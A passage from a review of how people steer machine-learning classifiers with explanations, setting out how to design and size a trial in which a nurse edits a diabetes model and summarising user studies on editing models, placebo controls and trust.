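An edit can do everything the nurse wanted and still harm patients. Suppose later tests find diabetes in 12 of the 30 patients who lost their flags. The edit corrected 18 mistakes and made 12 new ones, so if the eight unintended changes cancel out, accuracy on the 200 patients rises by 3 percentage points. But if 24 of the clinic's patients on the lists had diabetes and the model used to flag 22 of them, it now flags only 10. The hospital needs to measure accuracy both overall and by group, and it should choose the groups before the trial.

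Accuracy can't replace the intended effect as the measure of success either. Kenny and colleagues define success at improving a model by how well the changed model performs. That standard would count a lucky edit as a success and a correction like the plant physiologist's as a failure, because the correction lowered accuracy on the usual test images.

Persistence is the share of the change that survives later retraining. If 24 of the 30 flags are still gone after the hospital retrains on next month's records, 80% of the change has persisted. The change is likely to fade if the software only relabelled some old records, because new records will gradually outnumber them. A permanently deleted field stays out of later retraining, but new fields may bring its influence back.

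To measure reversibility, the researchers undo the edit and compare all 200 results with the originals. Retraining alone changed 13 of them, so a restored model that differs in about 13 cases is as close to the original as one could expect. If it differs in 40, the edit probably still has some influence.

Asking the nurse how many of the 40 flags her edit will remove, and how many of the other 160 results it will change, is more informative than asking her to predict each patient's result. If she predicts each result by assuming that her edit will work perfectly, she will be right about 30 of the 40 patients and 152 of the 160, or 91% in total, without understanding anything about the model. A nurse who answers "40 and 0" has steered well but overestimates her control, so she probably won't check for the ten patients her edit missed.

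### Why ratings are not enough

Trust and satisfaction are quicker to measure, since a questionnaire takes a few minutes. But an explanation can raise trust whether or not that trust is warranted. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants predicted first on their own and again after seeing an AI's suggestion, which in most cases came with an explanation.

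Text explanations made people more likely to adopt the AI's answer when it contradicted their own. People with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of such decisions when it was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong. A trust score would have reflected the persuasion, but not how little the explanations helped these people tell good advice from bad.

Spillner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither subjective ratings nor results on simplified stand-in tasks predicted how well people performed on real decision tasks. This is a reason to have nurses edit the model in the trial instead of only predicting its outputs.

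Ratings are still useful, because nurses may abandon a tool that frustrates them even if it works. The researchers should collect the ratings before they reveal the results, so that learning whether she succeeded doesn't affect a nurse's opinion of the interface.

### Comparison arms

If 80% of nurses steer successfully with explanations, their success could be due to the explanations, the controls or an easy task. Researchers can separate these possibilities by comparing the full interface with versions that each lack one part.

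| Comparison | What the nurse gets | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Controls without explanations | Working controls, and the scores but no reasons for them | What the explanations add to steering |
| Explanations without controls | Explanations of a model she cannot change | What acting on the model adds to understanding, workload and trust |
| Placebo control | Explanations, and controls that have no effect | How much of her sense of control comes from merely having controls |
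| Retraining with no edit | Nothing, since this needs no participants | How many results change anyway |

The main comparison is between users who have both explanations and controls and users who have controls alone, because users can succeed without explanations. A nurse without explanations may notice that similar patients get different scores and try deleting fields until the difference disappears. If nurses without explanations succeed as often as those with them, the hospital doesn't need explanations for this task, even if the nurses like having them.

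This comparison is fair only if the goal is stated in terms of patients, not data fields. A nurse without explanations can't ask to remove the clinic's influence if she doesn't know it exists, but she can ask that patients with equal measurements get equal scores. Both groups then have to find out what to edit.

A placebo has to be convincing. The software could retrain the model after each edit but ignore the nurse's changes, so that she waits as long as everyone else and sees a few flags change. The researchers must use past records, so that no patient's care depends on a control that does nothing, and they must tell the participants about the placebo afterwards.

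### A study that kept the information equal

Two interfaces in such a trial can also differ in how much information they give the user, as the explanations in John-Mathews's loan experiment did. Interactive interfaces have the same problem, because every adjustment can reveal something new about the model.

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to vary how much control people had without changing the information available to them. Participants steered only the search for counterfactuals, and the classifier never changed. The 64 participants were students of technical subjects with an average age of 23, and about half studied computer science. Most knew something about AI, but few knew much about explanations of it.

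The researchers invented a data set with inputs called A to E, so that participants could not use outside knowledge. A, B and C determined F, a yes-or-no outcome. D and E were related to each other but did not affect F. Over 30 minutes, participants studied ten cases and tried to work out which inputs mattered. They could click a button as often as they liked, and each click produced ten counterfactuals for the chosen case.

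Every screen had a slider for each input. The higher the setting, the less likely the search was to change that input, except that the lowest setting excluded the input. In the fixed group, all sliders stayed at zero. In the randomised group, the software moved them to random positions before each search. In the third group, participants moved the sliders themselves. Afterwards, everyone named the inputs that influenced F, predicted the outcome of new cases and chose changes that would reverse an outcome.

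| Average | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence about which inputs mattered, out of 7 | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
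| Cases selected plus searches run | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

People who controlled the sliders were significantly more frustrated than both other groups, and found the task significantly more demanding than the fixed group did. They explored about twice as much as the fixed group but understood the model no better. Kölmel and colleagues had expected the randomised group to understand the model best and be the most satisfied, but the groups did not differ significantly in objective understanding, confidence or satisfaction.

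The user-controlled group excluded inputs in a third of the settings, compared with 14% in the randomised group. The researchers suggest that participants did this to simplify the task. If so, they used some of their control to reduce the extra effort it caused.

A designer who relied on participants' self-ratings would have been misled. The fixed group rated its own understanding significantly higher than the user-controlled group did, but the two groups' test results were about the same. Kölmel and colleagues connect this with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand a complicated mechanism. Participants in the user-controlled group may have realized how much they didn't know when they tried the sliders.

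The study can't rule out a modest benefit. With about 21 people per group, a rough 95% interval for the effect of user control on objective understanding runs from 1.2 points worse than fixed sliders to 0.6 points better. Scores were also fairly high in all groups, and the researchers think the task may have been too simple for control to help. All groups had the same cases and unlimited searches, but their information wasn't exactly equal, because the fixed group never saw what the search would find with an input excluded.

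The result is weak evidence about whether nurses can correct a model, but it suggests that a slider for every field could exhaust them before they find the one for the clinic. Kölmel and colleagues recommend sensible defaults and short notes on what each adjustment can help test. In a steering trial, both groups with working controls should get this help. Otherwise, the researchers will again be comparing groups that have different amounts of information.

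### How many users the trial needs

To learn whether explanations help nurses, the researchers have to count each nurse, not each patient, as one independent case. The 200 patients on a nurse's lists all pass through the same edited model, so one good decision can change 30 results at once.

The researchers could count a nurse as successful if her net intended effect is at least 50 percentage points and her edit adds no more than 2 percentage points of side effects. The nurse in the invented trial would succeed, with a net intended effect of 60 points and 0.6 points of side effects. These limits are arbitrary, so the researchers should set them in advance with the clinicians who will have to deal with the errors.

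Suppose they expect 60% of nurses to succeed with controls alone and want to detect a rise to 80% with explanations. The usual approximation for the number of people in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which will find a difference by mistake in 5% of trials if none exists. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Here the result is

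$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.16)}{0.04} = 78.4$$

The trial therefore needs about 79 nurses per arm, or 158 for the main comparison. Comparing the full interface with three other versions requires about 105 per arm, using a stricter test that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. With 21 per arm, the size of Kölmel and colleagues' groups, the smallest rise the researchers could reliably detect would be from 60% to about 94%.

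### Who should take part

Few hospitals can spare 158 nurses, so it is tempting to use other participants. They can answer some of the questions.

| Participants | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted users | Whether a correct edit changes the model as meant | Whether people would make that edit |
| Language models | Whether instructions are unclear, and which designs deserve a trial | How many people would succeed |
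| Crowd workers | Whether people can operate the controls in a task that needs no special knowledge | Whether specialists would make sound edits in their own field |
| Domain experts | Whether the intended users can steer in their own work | Small differences, if few experts are available |

A scripted user is a program that makes corrections by a fixed rule, like the annotator that Teso and Kersting simulated. Its success rate is a useful upper limit on what to expect from real users. If a script that always marks the clinic succeeds with only 70% of the models, the hospital shouldn't plan a trial in the hope that 80% of nurses will succeed with the same control.

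Language models can imitate less perfect users. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 imaginary participants, each with a biography that the model writes without seeing the study. Researchers then read the participants' reasoning to check whether they understood each question as intended. Such a check could cheaply show that some readers take "remove the clinic" to mean removing its patients.

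Using language models in place of human participants is riskier when choosing between interfaces. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 language models an adapted version of the EXMOS task and compared their ranking of its three dashboards with the ranking from human users. Agreement averaged 0.57 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Twelve models scored above zero, but the other two, both recent Claude models, scored −0.50.

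An average of 0.57 is only modestly impressive, because half of all possible orders of three dashboards score 0.5 or more. Kenny and colleagues point out that the dashboards overlapped and that the differences between the human groups were small. They suggest using language models to help decide which designs to test on people. *ConSim* (2025) also evaluates explanations with simulated users, and it too rejects such users as a replacement for human studies.

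Simulated success rates can be even less reliable than rankings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers of an AI shopping assistant. On the hardest tasks, the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated customers, it succeeded with 39.0% of real ones. Switching the language model that played the customer shifted the overall success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Errors like these are as large as the effect the hospital wants to detect.

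The simulation was also less accurate for some groups, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists other comparisons of this kind, including one with 3,200 people that examined how language models misrepresent identity groups. A hospital with nurses from many backgrounds can't assume that simulated nurses represent all of them equally well.

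Crowd workers are real people and easy to recruit, but they may not read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones, and in the case with the hidden instruction the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants weren't simply careless. Spillner and colleagues conclude that people probably don't read explanations closely when the task is easy and the AI's suggestion doesn't surprise them.

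A steering trial should use a fault that is hard to correct without the explanation, and it should record whether participants opened the explanation. Otherwise, the groups with and without explanations might do equally well only because nobody read the explanations.

Crowd workers also lack the knowledge that makes the nurse's edits valuable. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented inputs, as Kölmel and colleagues did, but the hospital needs nurses to test whether they would recognise the clinic as a bad reason, or know when it is a good one. The EXMOS study recruited 70 healthcare professionals for its three dashboards, about 23 for each, which shows how hard it is to reach 79 per arm.

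Several hospitals could run the trial together. Alternatively, each nurse could correct two faulty models, one with explanations and one without, in random order. Comparing each nurse with herself usually takes fewer people, but what she learns from the first model may help her with the second. In either case, a senior nurse or doctor who doesn't know which interface each nurse used should review the nurses' stated goals. Otherwise the trial would count it as a success when a nurse achieves her goal of removing flags from patients who need them.

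## What users achieved when they steered classifiers

In several studies, researchers let people change working classifiers, though none of the studies below followed the whole procedure just described. In most of them, the researchers chose the goal, usually higher accuracy, and many participants reached it. Their success is weaker evidence that the nurse could make her model ignore the clinic, because she would choose that change herself and it would probably make the model less accurate.

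### Editing the weights of words

EluciDebug, the tool for sorting messages by topic, is the model for much of the later work. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) described it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*. In explanatory debugging, the system explains each prediction to the user, who then explains any correction back to the system.

EluciDebug used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on how often each word occurs in messages on each topic. It treats words as independent pieces of evidence, so it can add them up:

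$$\log\frac{P(A \mid m)}{P(B \mid m)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w \mid A)}{P(w \mid B)}$$

Here A and B are two topics, m is the message, and n is the number of times the word w occurs in m. The last logarithm is the word's weight.

Suppose the nurse used such a classifier to separate messages about staffing from messages about patients. "Tuesday" makes up 0.4% of the words in past staffing messages and 0.1% of the words in past patient messages, only because the rota comes out on Tuesdays. Each "Tuesday" then adds log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of staffing. If the rest of a message about a Tuesday discharge adds up to 1.0 in favour of patients, the classifier files it under staffing. Setting the weight of "Tuesday" to 0 corrects this message and any later one with the same problem. The nurse would be editing a number the model uses, so the software wouldn't have to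 infer the change she wanted.

Explanatory debugging improved participants' understanding of the system by 52% in an evaluation by Kulesza and colleagues. It also helped them correct the system's mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system. Explanatory debugging combines explanations with a new way to make corrections, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

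### Changing the training data to raise accuracy

Bhattacharya and colleagues gave healthcare workers EXMOS, a system for adjusting a diabetes model that combined many decision trees and was trained on the records of 768 women. Users could change the training data but could not edit the model directly. They could remove a variable, exclude patients above or below a set limit, or approve automatic corrections for problems such as extreme values. EXMOS then retrained the model and updated the explanations.

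The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three dashboards. The data dashboard showed how each measurement varied among the patients, listed suspicious patterns and rated the quality of the data. The model dashboard showed SHAP scores for the model as a whole and simple rules that approximated its predictions. The combined dashboard contained everything in the other two. Participants had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible, and the researchers asked them to finish with their most accurate version.

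| | Data dashboard | Model dashboard | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who raised accuracy | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
| Manual attempts that raised accuracy | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automatic attempts that raised accuracy | 43% | 34% | 59% |

The combined group reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the others. The difference between the data and model groups was not significant (p = 0.102). The percentages for these two groups correspond to 16 people out of 27 and 10 out of 25, but the paper lists 25 people in the data group and 27 in the model group. The paper probably swapped the two sizes, since the attempts also favour the data dashboard.

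The data dashboard had an advantage because all its controls changed the training data. A nurse who saw that many patients had a value of zero for some measurement could exclude them with a slider. One participant in a separate interview study noticed these zeros and suspected an error in the system, not something unusual about the patients. A list of important variables gave users less to act on. Of the 30 healthcare workers interviewed, 16 thought model explanations alone were not enough. Some already had firm opinions about which measurements matter in diabetes, and one saw the accuracy rise but could not tell why.

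The combined dashboard also gave people more information, so it is unclear whether the mixture of explanations helped or only the amount. The combined group reported a significantly higher workload. Although people steered better, the three groups scored about the same on a test of how well they understood the system. With a group of 18, however, the study could have missed a modest difference in understanding.

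Dropouts could also explain some of the combined dashboard's success. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who left questions unanswered or did not complete the tasks. If they assigned about 31 people to each dashboard, the combined group lost 13 and the other groups about four and six. The people who persisted with the most demanding dashboard may have been unusually capable or motivated. If we counted every dropout as a failure, about half the people would have succeeded with either the combined dashboard or the data dashboard.

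### Manual and automatic control

In EXMOS, manual changes succeeded more often than automatic ones with every dashboard, but users chose which kind to try. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) randomly assigned users to manual or automatic control in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*. Their 74 participants were doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees who had cared for people with diabetes. All had the combined dashboard and ten minutes to make a diabetes model more accurate. Half could select variables and patients themselves, while the others could only choose among automatic corrections.

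Accuracy improved for 84% of the manual group and 67% of the automatic group, or about 31 and 25 people out of 37. The 95% interval for that difference is roughly −3 to 35 percentage points, so these shares alone leave some doubt about whether the groups differed. However, the accuracy scores differed clearly (p < 0.001), and 71% of manual attempts succeeded, compared with 51% of automatic ones. Manual users clicked more but did not retrain the model significantly more often, so their better results did not come just from having more tries.

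Gains in understanding of the system during the task did not differ significantly between the manual and automatic groups (p = 0.68), although only the manual group's gain was significant on its own.

Both groups had the same explanations, so the experiment is good evidence that the kind of control matters, but it offers no evidence about what the explanations added. The EXMOS study also had no group without explanations. Bhattacharya and colleagues left out such a group because, in earlier studies without one, participants had responded positively only when they saw explanations. But without a comparison group, those studies can't show that the explanations caused the positive responses.

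### What a rise in accuracy is worth

EXMOS displayed the model's accuracy on test patients, whom it had not trained on. It is unclear from the descriptions of the two prototypes whether the test patients stayed the same when a user excluded a group such as everyone over 80. If the software also removed that group from the test, a user could raise the displayed accuracy without improving the model. This would favour the manual group in the 2025 study, because only they could choose which patients to exclude.

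Even with a fixed set of test patients, some of the improvement may have been luck, because users saw the accuracy after each retraining and could keep their best result. Any rise above the starting value also counted as a success. If the EXMOS test set held a fifth of the 768 patients, a single extra correct prediction would have been enough. The researchers could settle both doubts by testing everyone's final model on patients whose results nobody had seen.

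The larger problem for our purposes is that such studies make accuracy the goal. If the nurse took part with her own model and removing the clinic lowered its accuracy, the researchers would record that she had failed, and their instructions would encourage her to put the clinic back.

People don't necessarily want the most accurate model. To prepare for a study of editable explanations, Chen, Bai and colleagues (*Editable XAI*, 2026) asked 14 students to write rules they agreed with while trying to make them accurate. Most preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning, even when they had seen a more accurate rule. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." An experiment that rewards only accuracy would not reveal this conflict.

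### Writing the rules that a model follows

Chen and colleagues then tested something closer to a user's own goal with CoExplain, a system that summarises a neural network as a small decision tree. The user can change the tree's conditions or write new ones, and the software builds a network that follows the edited tree. The user can also ask the software to adjust the thresholds or rearrange the tree, and can limit how far the result departs from the original.

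The researchers deliberately created a disagreement between the user and the AI. They divided each of three data sets, on incomes, house prices and heart disease, into two parts with different patterns. They trained the AI on one part and derived a "guideline" tree from the other. They showed participants this tree as background knowledge, so a successful edit would move the AI towards the guideline.

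The 43 participants came from one university and studied many different subjects. One group could only read the AI's rules, another could edit them, and a third could edit them with the software's help.

| Average | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on guideline cases | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy on the AI's original cases | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Changes needed to turn the final tree into the guideline | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
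| Time spent editing | None | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |

The accuracy rows come closer than those in the EXMOS studies to separating the intended effect from side effects. When people edited the model alone, its accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points on the cases where they wanted it to change but fell by 19 on the cases it was originally trained for. With the software's help, accuracy rose by 26 points and fell by 9. Whether the loss matters depends on where the hospital uses the model. The hospital might accept worse predictions for patients it no longer admits, but not for half of its current patients.

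The gain on guideline cases is uncertain because the interface's overall effect on them was not significant and the results varied widely between the three data sets. The loss on the original cases was clear. The final trees came significantly closer to the guideline when editing was allowed, so participants did change the rules in the intended direction.

However, they had the guideline in front of them and could copy it. Copying is still useful, since the nurse might want to enter a clinical guideline into her model. But the study can't show that people can use an explanation to find a hidden fault and work out how to correct it. The participants were also mostly lay users, and Chen and colleagues warn that a system can adopt the mistakes of someone who doesn't know the subject.

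Editing also made the AI easier to predict. In the heart disease task, with the explanation hidden, people who had only read the rules predicted the AI's answer correctly 60.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for those who had edited alone and 84.4% for those who had edited with help. Writing a rule may well help people remember it, but the groups were also predicting different models, and the editors' models followed rules they had written themselves. This may not matter much for steering, because the nurse needs to predict the model as it behaves after her edit.

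Chen and colleagues also estimated how much work users would need to do to get the same result by correcting answers instead of rules. In a simulation of the heart disease task, the guideline tree labelled patients and the network learned from those labels. The network needed 148 labelled patients to match the average result of CoExplain's users. At 6.6 seconds per patient, the labelling would take about 16 minutes, nearly five times as long as the editing. Real users would probably need longer for difficult patients, and they would not label as consistently as the tree.

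### Changing one case at a time

Other researchers let people redirect a model for a single case and then use its new answer to make a decision. This helped little or not at all.

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues used a system that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with similar photographs. It divides the picture into a grid of 49 squares and marks the squares its answer depends on. Participants had to accept or reject the system's original answer, which was wrong for half the birds. One version of the interface showed a fixed explanation. The other also let participants choose which squares the system should use and see its new answer and explanation.

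Eighteen experts in machine learning, mostly graduate students, made 1,400 decisions. They were right 73.57% of the time when they could redirect the system and 72.68% of the time when they could not, not a significant difference. Being able to redirect the system did not help them catch its errors either. When its original answer was wrong, they correctly rejected it in 59.39% of cases when they could redirect the system and 60.13% when they could not.

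Participants seem to have treated a stable answer as a reliable one. When the system was wrong and kept its answer after they chose new squares, they rejected it only 52.55% of the time, barely above chance. When their choice changed the system's answer from wrong to right, they rejected the original answer 65.43% of the time. The nurse could make the same mistake if she tried a few changes to a patient's record, saw that the flag remained and concluded that it was correct.

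Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the task left little for people to improve, because the birds were usually clear and in the middle of the picture. The system also often gave the wrong answer even when people pointed it to the right squares. A study of 18 people could easily miss a gain of a few percentage points, but this one does not support the idea that more interaction automatically leads to better decisions.

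Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people correct a model in more meaningful terms. They used concept bottleneck models, networks that first estimate whether certain concepts are present and then base their answer on those estimates. A model for skin disease might estimate whether a picture shows a scale or a plaque before judging whether the disease is malignant. A doctor who sees no plaque can correct the estimate with a slider, and the model gives a new answer for that picture.

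In earlier automated tests, replacing wrong concept estimates with the true values made the models more accurate. Furby and colleagues tested whether people's corrections would do the same. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, including consultants and trainees, each diagnosed ten pictures. Separately, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves based on concepts such as the player's card total.

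| | Skin disease | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People with sliders | 12 | 52 |
| People who used them | 7 | 23 |
| Changes they made | 93 | 243 |
| Changes that altered the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

Dermatology participants who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of pictures correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. In blackjack, accuracy didn't differ significantly between users and non-users either. These comparisons are hard to interpret because participants chose whether to use the sliders, and those who did may have been more careful or less sure of the answer.

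The doctors' corrections generally left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but mostly failed to improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. Similarly, the nurse might correct a patient's blood glucose and find that the score hardly moved, because the model was relying mainly on the clinic. The fault would be in the model's weights, which her correction doesn't change, so it would also affect the next patient's score.

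Corrections did more good in blackjack when the researchers used a model that misread some cards. People could fix an obvious error, and the model's suggestions improved or stayed as good as before. Showing the concepts without sliders improved players' accuracy compared with showing only the suggested move (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). The explanation therefore helped a little in this game, but the added control had no clear effect.

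People can also use concepts to change a model permanently. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants chose concepts to remove from a model after the relationships between concepts in its data had changed. Removing the concepts they chose worked better than removing concepts at random and only slightly worse than training the model further. This result is more encouraging than those from moving a slider, which affects only one picture.

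### Steering without an explanation

People can sometimes influence a system without being told how it works. In the experiment for *Actionable AI*, 22 pairs of people tried to guide a simulated cart while an AI moved it to keep a pole balanced upright. Neither player knew the rules at the start. One could change the size and position of two circles that influenced the cart's movements, while the other, on a video call, could see the gates the cart had to pass through.

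After half an hour, 14 of the 22 pairs had averaged at least one gate passed in a row, and eight of these had averaged more than three. Twenty of the 22 players with the circles felt that they had an effect. They explained the effect as magnets, wind or gravity, and these ideas were often good enough to guide the cart even when they were wrong.

The experiment had no group without working controls, so it can't show how much the players contributed. One pair passed 12 gates in a row before they touched the circles, then never passed more than one in a row until their final attempt. The least successful pairs all did better on their first attempt, which began with the circles in a sensible default position, than on later ones. The most successful pair left most movements to the AI, and the circles changed its choice in under 5% of steps.

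The players' conditions also suited trial and error far better than the nurse's do. Players saw the cart react at once and could try again as soon as it crashed, whereas the nurse may wait months to learn whether a patient has diabetes and can't learn by letting patients come to harm. The circles changed the cart's behaviour only while they were on the screen, and the AI learned nothing from them, so they were a temporary intervention and not steering in the full sense.

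### Which comparisons are still missing

The more encouraging results with classifiers mostly come from studies in which people changed the model itself. But the studies also measured different things, so these results don't show that lasting changes work better. The EXMOS studies measured whether the model improved, while the studies of birds, skin disease and blackjack measured whether people, who could ignore the model, made better decisions.

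| Study | What people could change | What differed between the groups | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EluciDebug | The classifier | Explanations and controls together | People using a message classifier |
| EXMOS | The training data and so the model | The type and amount of explanation | 70 healthcare workers |
| Manual and automatic steering | The training data and so the model | The type of control | 74 healthcare workers |
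| Editable XAI | The model's rules | Whether people could edit, and with what help | 43 students, mostly lay users |
| Bird classification | The answer for one picture | Whether people could redirect the system | 18 machine-learning experts |
| Concept interventions | The answer for one case | In blackjack, the explanations and whether people could correct them | 12 dermatology experts and 104 lay players |
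| Cart and pole | Movement while the circles were in place | Nothing relevant to control | 44 members of the public |

Only the two EXMOS studies had specialists change a model in their own field, so they are the best evidence that people like the nurse can use such controls and get a measurable result within 15 minutes. Neither they nor the Editable XAI study lasted long enough to show whether the changes would persist after the model was retrained on data from new patients.

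No study in the table isolates what explanations add to steering, because none compares people who have explanations and controls with people who have the same controls alone. The cart players had only controls, and no second group received an explanation as well. The healthcare workers might have done nearly as well without any dashboard by removing one variable after another and watching the accuracy.

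None of these studies compares attributions with counterfactuals for steering. Two of the EXMOS dashboards included attributions, but none included counterfactuals, although Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest adding them. The sliders in the concept studies let people create their own counterfactuals, but only for one case at a time. For now, designers must rely on indirect evidence such as John-Mathews's loan experiment, in which participants changed an application, not a model. A more direct test could give one group of nurses attributions and another counterfactuals, with the same controls and the same amount of information, and ask both groups to adjust the model so that patients with equal measurements get equal scores.

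## When users feel in control but are not

A nurse can steer the diabetes model without realising it, or fail to steer it and believe she succeeded. In the trial described earlier, before seeing the results, each nurse predicts how many of 40 flags her edit will remove. Suppose three nurses do this, and the results exclude flags that retraining alone would have removed.

| | Flags she expected to remove | Flags her edit removed | Difference |
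|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A | 36 | 2 | +34 |
| Nurse B | 4 | 28 | −24 |
| Nurse C | 30 | 28 | +2 |

Nurse A has almost no control but thinks she has plenty. The software's logs would show her making one edit and then no longer checking the clinic's patients. Nurse B has much more control than she thinks. She would probably repeat an edit that had already worked, or keep overriding scores that the model now gets right.

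If the researchers surveyed the nurses only on how much control they felt, Nurse A's interface would score higher than Nurse B's. Averages can also mislead. The two nurses expected to remove 20 flags on average and removed 15, which looks like mild optimism even though both were badly wrong. The researchers should therefore report the size of each nurse's error.

### Controls that do nothing

*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) studied social-media feed settings, whose effects are hard for users to check. One setting was a slider that was supposed to select posts by popularity, but its placebo version shuffled them at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. The placebo raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

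People often blamed themselves when the feed was not what they expected, even if the control was random. A nurse who reacted this way would try another setting instead of reporting a fault, so a hospital that relied on complaints might never learn that the control was broken.

The effect on satisfaction may be much smaller than this. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested a similar slider on 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider, some a placebo, some no setting, and others a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users also found little difference.

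One reason for the small effect is that only 28% of people with a placebo slider used it. Those who did had an estimated 12% probability of feeling in control, compared with 8% otherwise, and people who felt in control tended to be more satisfied. The swap button did not noticeably raise satisfaction, so clicking alone was not enough. Hsu and colleagues think the benefit came from people expecting the slider to improve the feed.

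They also suggest that the original placebo may have been useful. Vaccaro and colleagues showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider let people see more posts, even if the selection was random. In the new study, people could see more posts by scrolling. A placebo in a steering trial could have a similar flaw if the nurses learned something about the model by watching flags change after each retraining.

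A satisfaction survey is a poor test of a control whether the placebo effect is large or small. In 2018, working and fake controls both raised satisfaction, and in 2025 neither raised it much. Suppose that 70% of nurses are satisfied with a working control and 65% with a placebo. If a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its control works and then hears from one satisfied nurse, it should raise its estimate only to

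$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.65} \approx 52\%$$

Asking users directly whether they feel in control is not much better. In the follow-up, people with a slider felt more in control even if they hadn't used it, but they were no more satisfied with the feed. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people who hadn't used the slider meant they could have changed the feed, while those who had used it meant they had changed it. People can also feel more in control without gaining any new control. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) found that people felt more in control of Facebook after learning that an algorithm selected the posts they saw, though their satisfaction stayed about the same.

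Having a choice doesn't seem to create false confidence by itself. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result unless it actually improved their chances. In the exceptions, some people already believed equivalent options differed. If the same is true of steering, a false sense of control would come more from what the nurse believes a button does than from clicking it. A button labelled "Ignore clinic" would mislead her if it only hid the clinic from the explanation.

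### When giving feedback lowers trust

People can also become too pessimistic about a system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 crowd workers checked boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around human faces in pictures. The researchers had prepared the boxes by hand. One group could delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections after each round of 30 pictures. The other group only said whether each result was correct.

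Nobody's feedback had any effect on the system, because the researchers had decided in advance whether its accuracy would rise from 70% to 90% over three rounds, stay at 80% or fall from 90% to 70%. Everyone saw it make 18 errors in 90 pictures. Whether its accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell, people who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than people who didn't.

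Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because they spent time correcting them and moved quickly past the correct results. People may also have found making corrections a nuisance. Yet those who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the system had used their input correctly than those who saw it stay the same. They credited their own corrections with an improvement that the researchers had planned.

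The study shows that someone can think less of a system after correcting it, even as it improves. A nurse who spent an hour fixing bad scores might therefore conclude that her edits had failed. Because the participants had no actual control, the study doesn't show that people fail to notice control they have.

### Does the type of task matter?

The group that drew boxes did more work than the other group and also believed that the system was learning from them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these two differences in an experiment with 107 people. Some corrected boxes and others only judged the results. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would learn from their answers and others that it would not. Accuracy was always 80%.

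Whether people believed the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes viewed the system's changes significantly more negatively than the other group did, but their trust did not differ significantly, and their estimates of its accuracy did not clearly differ (p = 0.050). The paper's abstract nevertheless states that feedback lowered both. The experiment also reused two groups from the 2020 study, so it is not an independent replication.

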